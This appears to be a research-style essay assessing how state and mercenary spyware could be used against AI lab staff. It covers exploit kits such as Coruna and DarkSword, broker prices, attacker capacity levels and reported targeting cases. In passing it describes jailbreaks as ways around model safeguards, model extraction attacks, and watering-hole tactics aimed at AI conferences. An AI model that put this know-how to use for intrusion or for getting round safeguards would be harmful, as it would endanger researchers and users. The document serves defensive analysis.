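- **Unreleased evaluation results.** Testers record what a model can do with its safeguards off, for instance in biology or in breaking into computers. Detailed results tell a reader which model is worth stealing or misusing, and which tools and instructions bring out the dangerous ability.
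- **Working ways around safeguards.** A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. It may be a page of text, and it works for anyone with access to the model until the developer blocks it.
- **Unpatched flaws that models have found.** A researcher who uses a model to search software for vulnerabilities may have a list of flaws that the software's makers haven't yet fixed. Each of these is a potential zero-day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, depending on the platform.
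- **Incident reports.** A report on a model that misbehaved, or on an intruder who got in, explains which defence failed and what the monitoring missed. It may also name the employees who raised the alarm.

Most of this is text, short enough to appear in an email or a chat, and much of it is outside the labs.

A leak often harms people other than those who lost the information. A stolen list of unpatched flaws puts users of the software at risk, most of whom have no connection with AI research. Someone who steals a jailbreak can use it to defraud or attack others. Leaked evaluation results may embarrass the developer and help its competitors, but they also endanger the public if they explain how to bring out a dangerous ability. A leaked incident report can endanger an employee who spoke in confidence. Researchers who consider only what they would lose themselves will therefore underestimate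 what their phones are worth to an intruder.

Some of this information should still be shared. Software makers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard of, and other developers can't check their own models for a weakness that one lab keeps to itself. Regulators and the public need evaluation results to judge whether a company should have released a model. A company may also claim security reasons for withholding a result that is merely embarrassing.

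Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share. They point out that spreading a technique for better medical reasoning is very different from spreading one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. They call the question of sharing general capability improvements "highly contested". They single out techniques applied after training, which are often cheap and could let a small team get much more out of a publicly available model.

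When deciding how to publish safety-relevant knowledge, it helps to ask who could act on it first. If a flaw has no fix, attackers can use it the day they read about it, so the finder should tell the maker privately and publish once users have had time to update. If a test shows that a common safeguard doesn't work, researchers can publish the conclusion so that developers and regulators can act, and release the exact prompts later. Publishing also benefits the researcher, because an intruder has much less reason to attack a phone that holds only published results.

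Spyware can reveal an unpublished weakness to an intruder, as publication would, but the people who could fix it don't know that anyone else has found it. The finder may go on treating it as confidential for months, which gives the intruder more time to exploit it.

### Are people an easier target than their phones?

The experts at RAND's workshop consistently named human intelligence, which means getting information through people, as the threat that deserved the highest priority, so they would probably have ranked phones lower. Human intelligence includes bribery, extortion, seduction and elicitation, as well as job candidates whom a foreign service has trained and placed. It also includes pressure on a whole organisation through investments or grants.

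Such methods are well suited to AI research because its culture rewards open discussion, and researchers themselves are often unsure whether an idea is publishable or a trade secret. It is also normal for a stranger at a conference to ask detailed technical questions.

Human methods can also be very cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which security testers tried to get sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries only by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. An attacker who can get someone into the office has little reason to use an expensive zero-click exploit on an employee's phone.

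The ranking warrants some caution. It is based on expert judgement rather than a count of actual thefts. Three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, while one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The published appendices don't include the scores for individual vectors, so readers can't tell by how much human methods outscored technical ones.

Even so, I would not expect a larger panel to reverse it.

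The ranking is plausible, because a recruited engineer can answer follow-up questions and point out which of ten documents matters, while an implant can collect only what is on the phone or within range of its microphone.

But an attacker doesn't have to choose between the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their vectors as individual techniques that a real campaign would combine, and spyware could help with human intelligence at several points:

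- **Choosing whom to approach.** Messages and calendars reveal who works on what. They may also reveal who is in debt, angry with a manager or looking for another job.
- **Preparing the conversation.** Someone who has read a researcher's messages knows which conference they will attend and which problem they are stuck on, and can arrive with a helpful suggestion.
- **Finding material for extortion.** A phone may contain medical records, intimate photographs or evidence of an affair.
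- **Checking on a recruit.** An implant can show whether the person has reported the approach to the lab's security team.

An intruder can use the contact list on one phone to identify a large part of a research team, along with the partners and friends through whom someone might reach its members, because relatively few people work on frontier AI and many of them know each other.

These uses are inferences from what an implant can collect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no case in which spyware helped recruit someone at an AI lab. The closest evidence in the civil society cases is from Morocco, where smear campaigns against journalists used material that probably came from surveillance. That was public intimidation rather than recruitment, but it shows that a government may use private information against the person it came from.

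A recruited colleague can also help an intruder get into the target's phone by supplying a private number, saying which model the target uses, or picking up the phone while it lies unlocked on a desk.

Zero-click spyware lets an attacker abroad spy on lab staff without meeting them or persuading them to cooperate. A recruiter has to approach people, any of whom may report it, and risks arrest. Training staff to recognise bribery and elicitation is worthwhile, but it can't stop an implant from recording a conversation between two loyal employees.

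## Who could use spyware against AI researchers, and with what means?

Many people might like to read an AI researcher's messages, but far fewer could get an implant onto an up-to-date phone. RAND grades attackers by what they can put into a single operation, which it calls operational capacity (OC). The scale comes from its study of model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions for insights:

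| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Leading state hacking groups, many intelligence agencies |
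| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The numbers are rough upper limits for one operation. Attackers at OC4 and above can also get legal cover and access to communications networks from the state. A top state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only its few highest-priority operations.

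### Where spyware users fall on the scale

None of the five definitions mentions mercenary spyware, so placing its users takes some judgement.

A hack-for-hire firm belongs at OC2 for most of its work and at OC3 for its best-paid jobs. RAND puts industrial espionage organisations at OC3, and BellTroX fits that description because it has corporate clients. But it reportedly had at least 13,000 targets, or over 1,600 a year, and it can't have given each one the OC3 level of effort, which is ten professionals working for months. Most targets probably got a few deceptive emails, which a phishing-resistant login would largely defeat.

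Customers of mercenary spyware vendors are harder to place because their tools can be far more advanced than their own skills. A police unit with a dozen operators may have an exploit chain it could never have built, which lets it do what an OC4 attacker does against a phone. When it tries to use a stolen password to move through a lab's servers, the vendor's product helps much less and the unit has to rely on its own people. OC3 is therefore a fair placement for the whole operation, although a defence designed for OC3 may fail to protect the phone. A customer that is a strong intelligence agency belongs at OC4.

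A leading intelligence service routinely works at OC4. It runs more than 100 such operations a year, so it could attack an AI lab without ranking it as its most important target in the world. A single operation can also cover many employees' phones. The service would reserve OC5 for something like a sustained effort to steal both a lab's weights and its research, using recruits inside the company and equipment tampered with before delivery. The scale describes only what attackers can do, so it isn't evidence that such an effort is under way.

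### The vendors in 2026

American investors now own much of what people still tend to call the Israeli spyware industry. AE Industrial Partners, a US private equity firm, bought Paragon in late 2024. NSO Group confirmed in October 2025 that a group of American investors had taken control of the company. Candiru, now called Integrity Labs, has also been sold.

Pegasus has still been used against civil society since NSO changed owners. The Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that in 2026 Pegasus infected the phone of Vladan Djokic, rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the student protests (KSAT, *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says*, 2026). Serbian authorities have denied being behind earlier attacks of this kind.

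Intellexa is still active despite the sanctions the United States imposed in 2024. Besides its ad-based delivery system, it has an unusually large supply of exploits. Google has linked it to 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days that Google's own researchers have documented since 2021. That count includes only flaws that were discovered, so Intellexa's real share could be larger or smaller. Because Intellexa can replace its exploits so often, it doesn't lose its business when Apple or Google fixes one.

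American pressure on a few well-known spyware vendors does little to restrain smaller ones, which get less attention. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish company, used an iPhone exploit chain in Turkey in November 2025 and in Malaysia two months later.

### Do the states that want AI secrets buy or build?

Few states have companies that could use a stolen training recipe. Outside the United States, China is the clearest example, and CERT-FR lists it among the states that build their own phone spyware. So the states with the most to gain from a lab's research mostly don't depend on a vendor like NSO.

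Foreign intelligence services also have good reasons not to use commercial spyware against American AI labs. A customer has to trust the vendor with the identity of its targets, and perhaps with the data it collects from them. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reported Tusk's claim that NSO had access to data gathered with Pegasus in Poland. NSO has long denied having such access or any role in its customers' operations, but a foreign service can't easily check that denial. NSO also has American owners, so it would be reckless to use its spyware against an American lab.

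A state can also combine building and buying by writing its own implant and buying the exploits that deliver it from a broker, which keeps the spyware vendor out of the operation. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the US Treasury sanctioned one such broker in February 2026. Operation Zero had acquired at least eight proprietary tools made for the exclusive use of the US government and its allies.

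According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Peter Williams stole eight exploit components over three years from his employer, a U.S. defense contractor, and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. His contracts included further payments for supporting the components after the sale. Williams put the company's loss at $35 million.

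Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* adds that Trenchant put Williams in charge of investigating the suspected leak, and that one of his subordinates lost their job over it. Sellers can't control who gets their code once buyers have a copy. Williams discovered that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians, and he kept selling.

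China has had its own market. *Edge Under Siege*, by Trend Micro's business security arm, TrendAI, cites an archived price list from a Chinese buying programme called Nvwa. Most such programmes have disappeared from public view since regulations changed, so outsiders know much less about what Chinese services can obtain than about what a broker in the Gulf offers.

Customers of mercenary spyware companies are still relevant to AI researchers. A government with no AI industry might want to know what an outside researcher is about to publish on its use of facial recognition, or who has been talking to that researcher. Governments have spied on journalists for similar reasons, and purchased spyware is enough to do it.

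### How Coruna changed hands

The best-documented case of a tool spreading is an iPhone exploit kit that its developers called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes five full exploit chains, built from 23 exploits, that together covered iPhones running iOS 13 (released in September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). The attack began when the phone's browser loaded a malicious page.

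Google's researchers met the kit three times within a year, each time with a different user:

1. In February 2025 they captured part of a chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using in highly targeted attacks.
2. That summer they found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, among them shops and sellers of industrial equipment. It attacked only selected iPhone users in one location. Google attributes this campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group that it calls UNC6353.
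3. At the end of the year they found the entire kit on a large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. These attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever it was. The group behind them, which Google calls UNC6691, operates from China and wants money.

The criminals had replaced the final payload with one that searched the phone's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the word sequences that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. On one site they mistakenly installed a version meant for developers, with the internal names of all the exploits still readable, and Google learned the kit's name from it.

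It is unknown how Coruna passed from one group to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the pattern suggests an active market for second-hand exploits, and the resale of Williams's code is an example of how such a market could work. Neither Google nor the Department of Justice connects Williams to Coruna.

Sources also disagree about where Coruna originated. *Coruna Exploit* (2026), from iVerify, a mobile security firm that had tracked the kit independently, states that the United States built it and that somebody later leaked or stole it. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) describes a US origin only as possible. Google found extensive documentation in native English but names no country. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, points out that two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that attackers had first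 used as zero-days in Operation Triangulation. This is a real link, but two teams can exploit the same flaw, particularly once it is public. An American origin is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

The timing matters more to a defender than the origin. In February 2025 Google captured an exploit for a browser flaw that Apple had fixed more than a year earlier, in iOS 17.3. None of the 23 exploits works against a current iPhone, and the kit stopped running if the phone was in Lockdown Mode. But ordinary criminals had a tool of OC4 quality about ten months after Google first saw a surveillance customer using it. If a researcher keeps an old phone for travel, or puts off updates for a year, criminals as well as states may be able to break into it.

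### How DarkSword compares

DarkSword spread more like a product on general sale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes several unconnected users deploying it within weeks of each other, beginning in November 2025. One group lured people in Saudi Arabia to a fake Snapchat site. Customers of PARS Defense used it in Turkey and Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, had put DarkSword on Ukrainian websites by December 2025, and that campaign was still running in March 2026.

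| | Coruna | DarkSword |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone software attacked | iOS 13 to 17.2.1 | iOS 18.4 to 18.7 |
| Contents | 23 exploits in five chains | One chain using six flaws |
| How it spread | From one known user to the next during 2025 | Several users at about the same time |
| State of the fixes | Apple had fixed the flaws before the later campaigns | Apple fixed the last of them in iOS 26.3, in early 2026 |

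The last row is the worrying one because DarkSword's users were attacking software that was only months old, and at least one of the six flaws was still unpatched when Google saw the first attacks. (Apple skipped from version 18 to version 26, so iOS 26.3 is closer to iOS 18 than the numbers suggest.) Coruna was already old when it reached its later users, so prompt updates would have protected a phone from it. Against DarkSword, they would have removed most of the flaws, though perhaps not in time.

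The users' skills also varied widely. The code on the fake Snapchat site at one point tried the iOS 18.7 exploit on every phone, regardless of its iOS version. PARS Defense's customers had code that matched the exploits to the phone's version and encrypted them in transit. UNC6353 left a comment in Russian in its code. So people who could hardly have found six iPhone flaws themselves were able to use a chain that exploited them. Customers of mercenary spyware vendors are hard to place on RAND's scale because their tools exceed their own skills in the same way.

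UNC6353's implant copied what was already on the phone, including iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram data, saved passwords, browser cookies, notes and location history. It did not run continuously, but copying a safety researcher's phone once might be enough to get what an attacker wants.

Both kits needed the victim's browser to load a page, but on the Ukrainian sites that page belonged to a legitimate business. Security people call this a watering hole attack, because the attacker waits at a place the targets already go. An attacker interested in AI research could try the same with a conference website or a small research group's blog, which would reach many people in the field with little effort and without needing their phone numbers.

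### What exploits cost

Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, buys zero-days and sells them to institutional clients. TrendAI compiled its published offers, along with those of other buyers, as of early 2026:

| What the seller delivers | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone zero-click chain | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android zero-click chain | $5 million |
| One-click chain for the Safari browser | $2.5 million to $3.5 million |
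| Windows zero-click chain | $1 million |
| Exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 |

The highest offer on Crowdfense's 2024 price list was $7 million to $9 million for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message, according to Security Affairs. In 2019 the broker had offered $3 million for a zero-click exploit on either iPhone or Android. Security Affairs attributes the increase to better product security. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised up to $20 million. SecurityWeek compares this with its rivals' much lower offers, but Operation Zero's chief executive claimed that those rivals hadn't updated their public lists.

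These are offers, which also serve as advertising. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) separates brokers' price lists from sales supported by documents or named sources. One supported figure is the $900,000 paid to the firm Azimuth for getting into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. Williams's sales are another check. A US attorney put them at up to $4 million for eight components, or at most about $500,000 each on average, though these were parts of an attack and not complete chains. Real prices seem to be high, but the $20 million offer is not good evidence of the going rate.

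Even at the low end of the price range, an iPhone zero-click chain costs five times the budget of an OC3 operation. An OC4 operation would have to spend at least half of its $10 million budget to buy one. However, few attackers would buy a chain for a single target, and vendors exist partly to spread the cost over many customers.

Suppose a zero-click exploit chain costs $6 million and its owner expects to use it on 50 phones before somebody discovers it. Each attack then costs $120,000. If one lab employee's phone holds a training method worth $200 million to the thief, the attack breaks even at a 0.06% chance of success. Even a chain bought for that one phone would break even at 3%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. The price of a zero-click chain protects people whose phones contain little of value to a rich attacker, but hardly protects someone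 who knows how a frontier model is trained. A policy researcher or an outside evaluator is somewhere in between, and may become a much more valuable target in the few weeks before a major release.

Each use of an exploit chain also risks exposing it, because Apple, WhatsApp or the Citizen Lab might detect it and get the vulnerabilities fixed. That risk is higher with security-conscious lab employees backed by a professional security team than with an isolated activist, so an attacker might save its best tools for targets it can't reach any other way.

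An attacker often doesn't need phone spyware. By TrendAI's figures, 50 to 70 exploits for corporate network devices can be bought for the price of one iPhone zero-click chain. These devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that let staff connect from home, lead directly to a company's internal systems. In attacks on Ivanti gateways, intruders stole session cookies and used them to enter internal applications without a second login check. TrendAI sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing them, but Crowdfense's prices also imply that network device exploits cost less than iPhone chains. An attacker who wants a lab's documents may well start with its network. A phone is the better target when the attacker wants conversations, or when the person works outside any company network worth breaking into.

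### Does AI make exploits cheaper or phones safer?

An exploit's price depends largely on how long it will keep working. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) describes an exploit's value as the payoff a particular buyer can expect from the access, minus the costs of finding, combining and maintaining the flaws and the risk of exposure. He argues that AI is shortening the timescale for both attackers and defenders.

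There is evidence that attackers benefit from AI. Google reported in 2026 on a zero-day found with AI. In August 2025, the magazine *Phrack* published data from the computer of a hacker whom TrendAI, which analysed the data, considers probably aligned with China. The browsing history included heavy use of AI tools for translating code between programming languages, as well as coding assistants and general chatbots. Google also noticed comments in the Coruna criminals' payload that looked as if a language model had written them.

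Translating code and writing comments are ordinary programming tasks, however, and don't show that AI found the flaws. A single zero-day is also much less than a phone exploit chain, which may need half a dozen flaws that work together reliably. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can reuse them with newly discovered flaws. The more serious possibility is that AI supplies those flaws, which could let these groups build new chains with much less skill than the original developers needed.

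Defenders have the same kind of tools and some advantages in using them. Phone makers can search their own source code for flaws before release and can send one fix to every customer. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release.

Chains are also fragile, because fixing one flaw can break the whole chain. If defenders have a 10% chance of finding each flaw within a year, and the discoveries are independent, a chain that needs six flaws, like DarkSword, has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of surviving the year. If AI raises the chance of finding each flaw to 30%, the chain's chance of survival falls to 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The real effect would be smaller, because a vendor with spare flaws can replace one that is fixed, and AI may help it find more. Intellexa's record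 suggests that some vendors have plenty of spares.

Prices don't yet show which effect is stronger. The rise from $3 million in 2019 to $5 million or more in 2024 came mostly before AI was much good at finding flaws. Crowdfense offered the same amount for an iPhone zero-click chain in early 2026 as in 2024, which could mean that the two effects cancel out, or only that Crowdfense hadn't updated its price list.

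The most likely result is a wider security gap between phones that are up to date and phones that aren't. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI should help them build a working exploit before slower users install the fix. On up-to-date phones, exploit chains may become scarcer and stop working sooner. That would help most owners, but a vendor or state that could use a chain only a few more times would save it for the most valuable targets, which would still include some people at frontier labs.

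## Have AI researchers and lab staff been targeted?

As of November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of spyware on the phone of anyone at a frontier AI lab. Attackers have certainly tried to get into the computers and accounts of people in the field, and one security company suspects that they reached phones too. The cases differ a lot in how much they establish, so it helps to grade them:

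- **Confirmed infection**: investigators found the spyware, or clear traces of it, on the device.
- **Confirmed attempt**: investigators have the malicious message or equipment, but no evidence that it worked.
- **Circumstantial**: the facts fit an attack but also have a plausible innocent explanation.
- **Exposure only**: a device or network came into contact with an attacker's system, and nothing indicates that the attacker had chosen it.

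Five public cases involve people or companies in AI:

| Case | Who was affected | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sent by email, 2024 | Fewer than ten people tied to one American AI organisation | Confirmed attempt |
| Unusual iPhone crashes, 2024 to 2025 | Six devices, at least one tied to an AI company | Circumstantial |
| Discover-Tech's ads, 2026 | The networks of Nvidia and other chip companies | Exposure only |
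| Fake login pages, 2026 | AI policy experts at think tanks, universities and law firms | Confirmed attempt |
| Hidden recorder, 2026 | People meeting in an executive conference room at OpenAI | Confirmed attempt at eavesdropping, without spyware |

### Emails to a handful of people

In 2024 the email security company Proofpoint found a phishing campaign against fewer than ten people, all connected with one leading American AI organisation it didn't name. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the attackers were a Chinese-speaking group. They wrote from a free email account, pretended to be a user having trouble with an AI tool, and attached a zip file that supposedly explained the problem. The file contained a trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. Cisco had found nearly identical malware in November 2023, in attacks on people in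 Central and East Asia.

The malware was ordinary and the victim had to open the file, so this was far less sophisticated than a zero-click attack. The choice of recipients is more significant, because criminals usually send phishing emails to thousands of people, while this group had selected a few specific targets.

ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* recounts what appears to be the same campaign. It names the group as UNK_SweetSpecter and lists academics, government bodies and OpenAI employees among the targets. OpenAI may therefore be the unnamed organisation, though the two articles don't confirm this. Neither reports that anyone's computer was infected.

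ITPro mainly covers a newer campaign by a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In July 2026 the group emailed American AI policy experts, posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist. One email invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee". The group also posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in an incident that RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* dates to February 2026.

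If the recipient replied, the next message led to a fake Microsoft login window. It passed whatever the victim typed to the real Microsoft service and kept copies of the password, the one-time code and the session cookie. RBC-Ukraine also mentions a document containing malware, but ITPro's more detailed account describes only the fake login. Proofpoint has not confirmed any successful break-in, and it warns that the campaign may be larger than it saw.

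TA419 had been phishing think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. Proofpoint regards the approach to AI experts as an extension of the group's usual interest in American policy. The group probably wanted to know what the US government would do about AI and export controls, so the campaign is poor evidence of an effort to steal training methods. It strongly suggests that people who work outside the labs can be state targets too. An outside researcher who deals with Anthropic would also have good reason to answer an email from one of its managers.

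### Six iPhones and a rare crash

The only public evidence that points to spyware on the phone of someone at an AI company comes from iVerify, which sells phone security. Its *What's in a (Nick)name*, published in June 2025, describes a flaw in iMessage that iVerify calls NICKNAME.

iMessage users can share a name and photo with the people they write to. When someone changes theirs, the recipient's phone receives a "nickname update" and processes it without any action by the owner. Before iOS 18.3, one part of iMessage could be reading the stored updates while another part was changing them. If updates arrived in quick succession, the first part might try to use memory that the phone had already released, and the messaging process would crash. Attackers can sometimes turn a memory error like this into a way to run their own code.

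iVerify collects crash logs from its users' devices. It had logs from nearly 50,000 devices for April 2024 to January 2025, and crashes involving nickname updates made up less than 0.001% of them. (A table in the same report gives 0.0016%.) The company found these crashes only on the phones of people in political campaigns, media organisations, technology companies and governments in the United States and the European Union. Two of the phones provided further evidence:

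- A senior EU government official received a threat notification from Apple about 30 days after the crash.
- On another phone, folders for message attachments changed about 20 seconds after the crash and were empty when iVerify examined them. Something similar happened about 80 days later. Known spyware has removed its traces in this way, but iVerify accepts that the owner could simply have deleted messages in bulk.

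iVerify has "moderate confidence" that someone tried to attack these phones, and the same confidence that the attacker got into at least one. It has no copy of an exploit or an implant. It also thinks that an attacker would have needed further flaws to make use of this one. In its tests it could send a nickname update only after the sender and recipient had already been in contact, and it left open how an attacker would get around that.

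The number six comes from press coverage, which doesn't agree on the details. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* reports that four devices had traces linked to the flaw and two had clear signs of exploitation. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* reports that three had unusual crashes. The connection with an AI company also comes from Axios, while iVerify's own report mentions only technology companies.

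Apple rejected the conclusion. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, called the flaw a "conventional software bug" and said Apple had no credible indication that anyone had used it in an attack. He based this on data from Apple's devices and added that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence.

### How much the rarity proves

A rare crash isn't suspicious in itself, because a bug that appears only when two operations collide at the wrong moment will be rare even without an attack. iVerify's argument depends more on who owned the phones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many of iVerify's users would count as likely targets.

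According to SecurityWeek, iVerify found traces of the flaw on four devices. If one user in ten is a likely target and the crashes struck at random, the chance that all four phones would belong to likely targets is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If seven users in ten are likely targets, the chance is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the result would not be very surprising.

iVerify says that the overwhelming majority of its users are rank-and-file individuals, which favours the lower figure. But it counts employees of technology companies and government agencies among them, and "technology companies" and "governments" are also two of its four categories of likely target. If it chose those categories after seeing whose phones had crashed, the match is less impressive still.

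The crashes may not have been random either. Journalists and campaign staff probably message far more new people than most users do, so they would receive more nickname updates and encounter the bug more often. According to SecurityWeek, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had previously targeted all the victims. That makes another attack on them plausible, but people who have been targeted before are also more likely to install a product like iVerify's.

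Both companies have a commercial interest in their own account, since iVerify sells protection against this kind of attack and Apple sells the phone. Apple's denial deserves some weight because the company regularly warns users about spyware, fixes flaws that attackers have used, and can draw on data from far more phones than iVerify. But its statement includes no figures that an outsider could check. The threat notification shows that Apple believed somebody had targeted the EU official, perhaps by a different route.

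One or two of these phones were quite possibly attacked. The evidence that the person at the AI company was a target is weaker, because the notification went to a government official and nobody has said whose phone had the emptied folders. Rocky Cole of iVerify himself described the findings to Axios as "a body of circumstantial evidence".

### The recorder behind the television

The clearest sign that somebody wanted to hear what people say inside a lab is a case involving a recording device rather than spyware. *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the US Justice Department's account. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI found the device in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where it had been for two days. Security staff later found a similar device in an OpenAI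 engineer's bag, along with his wallet and ID, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Prosecutors allege that he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the location of the company's leadership. They also cite chatbot questions about building and hiding an audio recorder, sent from an account associated with his spouse. He is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, and no court has decided the case. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. It is unclear whether he acted alone, for a competitor or for a state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*.

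OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but the FBI identified it as a hobbyist circuit board that the manufacturer sells for $14. That fits the view of RAND's experts, who ranked human methods above technical ones. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team sweeping for surveillance equipment found the recorder. Such a sweep would be much less likely to expose spyware on a phone that its owner brings to the meeting.

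### What Google's statement covers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported in February 2026 that Google had observed no direct attacks by state-backed hacking groups on frontier models or generative AI products during 2025. Google trains frontier models and follows these groups closely, so this is evidence that states were not constantly trying to break into AI systems.

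However, the statement is about models and products, and an implant that records a researcher's meetings attacks neither. Google could have seen several infected phones at AI labs without contradicting it. Google can also report only what it observed, and it presumably sees much more of its own systems than of its competitors'. TA419's emails are consistent with the statement too, because the group was after policy experts' Microsoft accounts.

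Google has seen frequent model extraction attacks, in which someone with legitimate access sends a model a very large number of prompts and uses the answers to train another model. One campaign involved more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google attributes such attacks to private companies and researchers around the world.

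Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that thieves used to have to break in to steal a company's technology, but no longer do for many AI services. This may be one reason there are few known break-ins. But a model's answers won't give a thief the lab's training recipe or an unpublished evaluation, so anyone who wants those still has a reason to target the people who have them.

### Attacks on people in comparable jobs

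With so few cases from AI itself, it makes sense to look at other people whose work makes them valuable to an intruder.

The closest precedent is Operation Triangulation, the campaign against staff at the Russian company Kaspersky. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Dissects Spyware Used in iOS Zero-Click Attacks* reports that the campaign, which Kaspersky disclosed in 2023, targeted several dozen iPhones belonging to senior employees. An iMessage attachment infected the phones without a click, and the attackers' software then deleted the message. The implant could copy files, extract saved passwords and track the phone's location. It also watched for new or changed files whose names matched patterns the attackers had set. It removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period.

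This is a confirmed infection, and it weakens the hope that attackers will avoid using their best exploits on people likely to notice them. The attackers used a zero-click exploit chain on dozens of people at a malware-analysis company, and were caught only after they had infected the phones. A lab's good security team may therefore deter some attackers, but not those who want the information badly enough.

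Kaspersky's employees may have been targeted for reasons that don't apply to AI labs. On the day Kaspersky disclosed the attack, Russia's security service, the FSB, accused US intelligence of spying on thousands of iPhones in Russia, including some at foreign diplomatic missions. If that was the same campaign, the employees were among many targets.

TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Apple had warned an exploit developer about a spyware attack on his phone. Such a warning is good evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. An exploit developer, like an AI researcher, may know unpublished technical methods that a government would pay a lot for.

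Defence workers are a much larger comparison group. In February 2026 Google reported that state-backed hackers were increasingly targeting defence employees' personal devices and home networks, according to The News International's *Google warns of state-sponsored cyberattacks targeting defense sector employees*. APT5, a group linked to China, wrote convincing phishing emails using information about employees' children, their location or local elections. Luke McNamara of Google said such attacks are harder to detect because they happen outside the corporate network. National Technology News' *Google warns defence workers increasingly targeted by state-backed hackers* adds that the targets included job applicants and smaller manufacturers of components with both civilian and military uses.

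These findings apply fairly directly to AI. A state that can't easily get into a lab's servers can target an employee's home laptop or a small evaluation company instead. The findings don't show how often attackers used zero-click spyware, and most of the examples involve phishing or fake job offers.

*UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes an attack that relied on deception rather than an exploit. UNC1069, a financially motivated group with suspected links to North Korea, used a cryptocurrency executive's hijacked Telegram account to contact someone at a financial technology firm, build rapport, and invite them to a video meeting. The victim reported seeing what looked like a deepfake, an AI-generated video, of another company's chief executive, but investigators could not confirm this.

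The fake meeting page then falsely reported that the victim's sound wasn't working and gave commands that were supposed to fix it. When the victim ran them on a Mac, they installed the first of seven kinds of malware. Together, these programs could collect saved passwords, browser data, Telegram messages and notes, record what the victim typed, and copy browser cookies. Inman and Hernandez believe the attackers wanted to steal cryptocurrency and use the victim's identity to deceive the next target.

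This was a confirmed infection of a computer, but the victim didn't work in AI. UNC1069 usually approaches cryptocurrency companies, software developers and venture capital firms. AI start-ups regularly deal with developers and investors, so a similar invitation from a known contact would seem normal to their staff. Inman and Hernandez add that North Korean groups have moved from personal to corporate devices in the past.

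### What the lack of public cases can show

The absence of public cases proves little about whether lab staff have been infected with spyware, especially if few discoveries are disclosed. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators discover one in five infections among lab staff and that one in ten of those discoveries becomes public. Then 2% of infections become public, and if there had been 20 infections, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If half of the discoveries became public, as might happen with journalists who go to the Citizen Lab, the chance would fall to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

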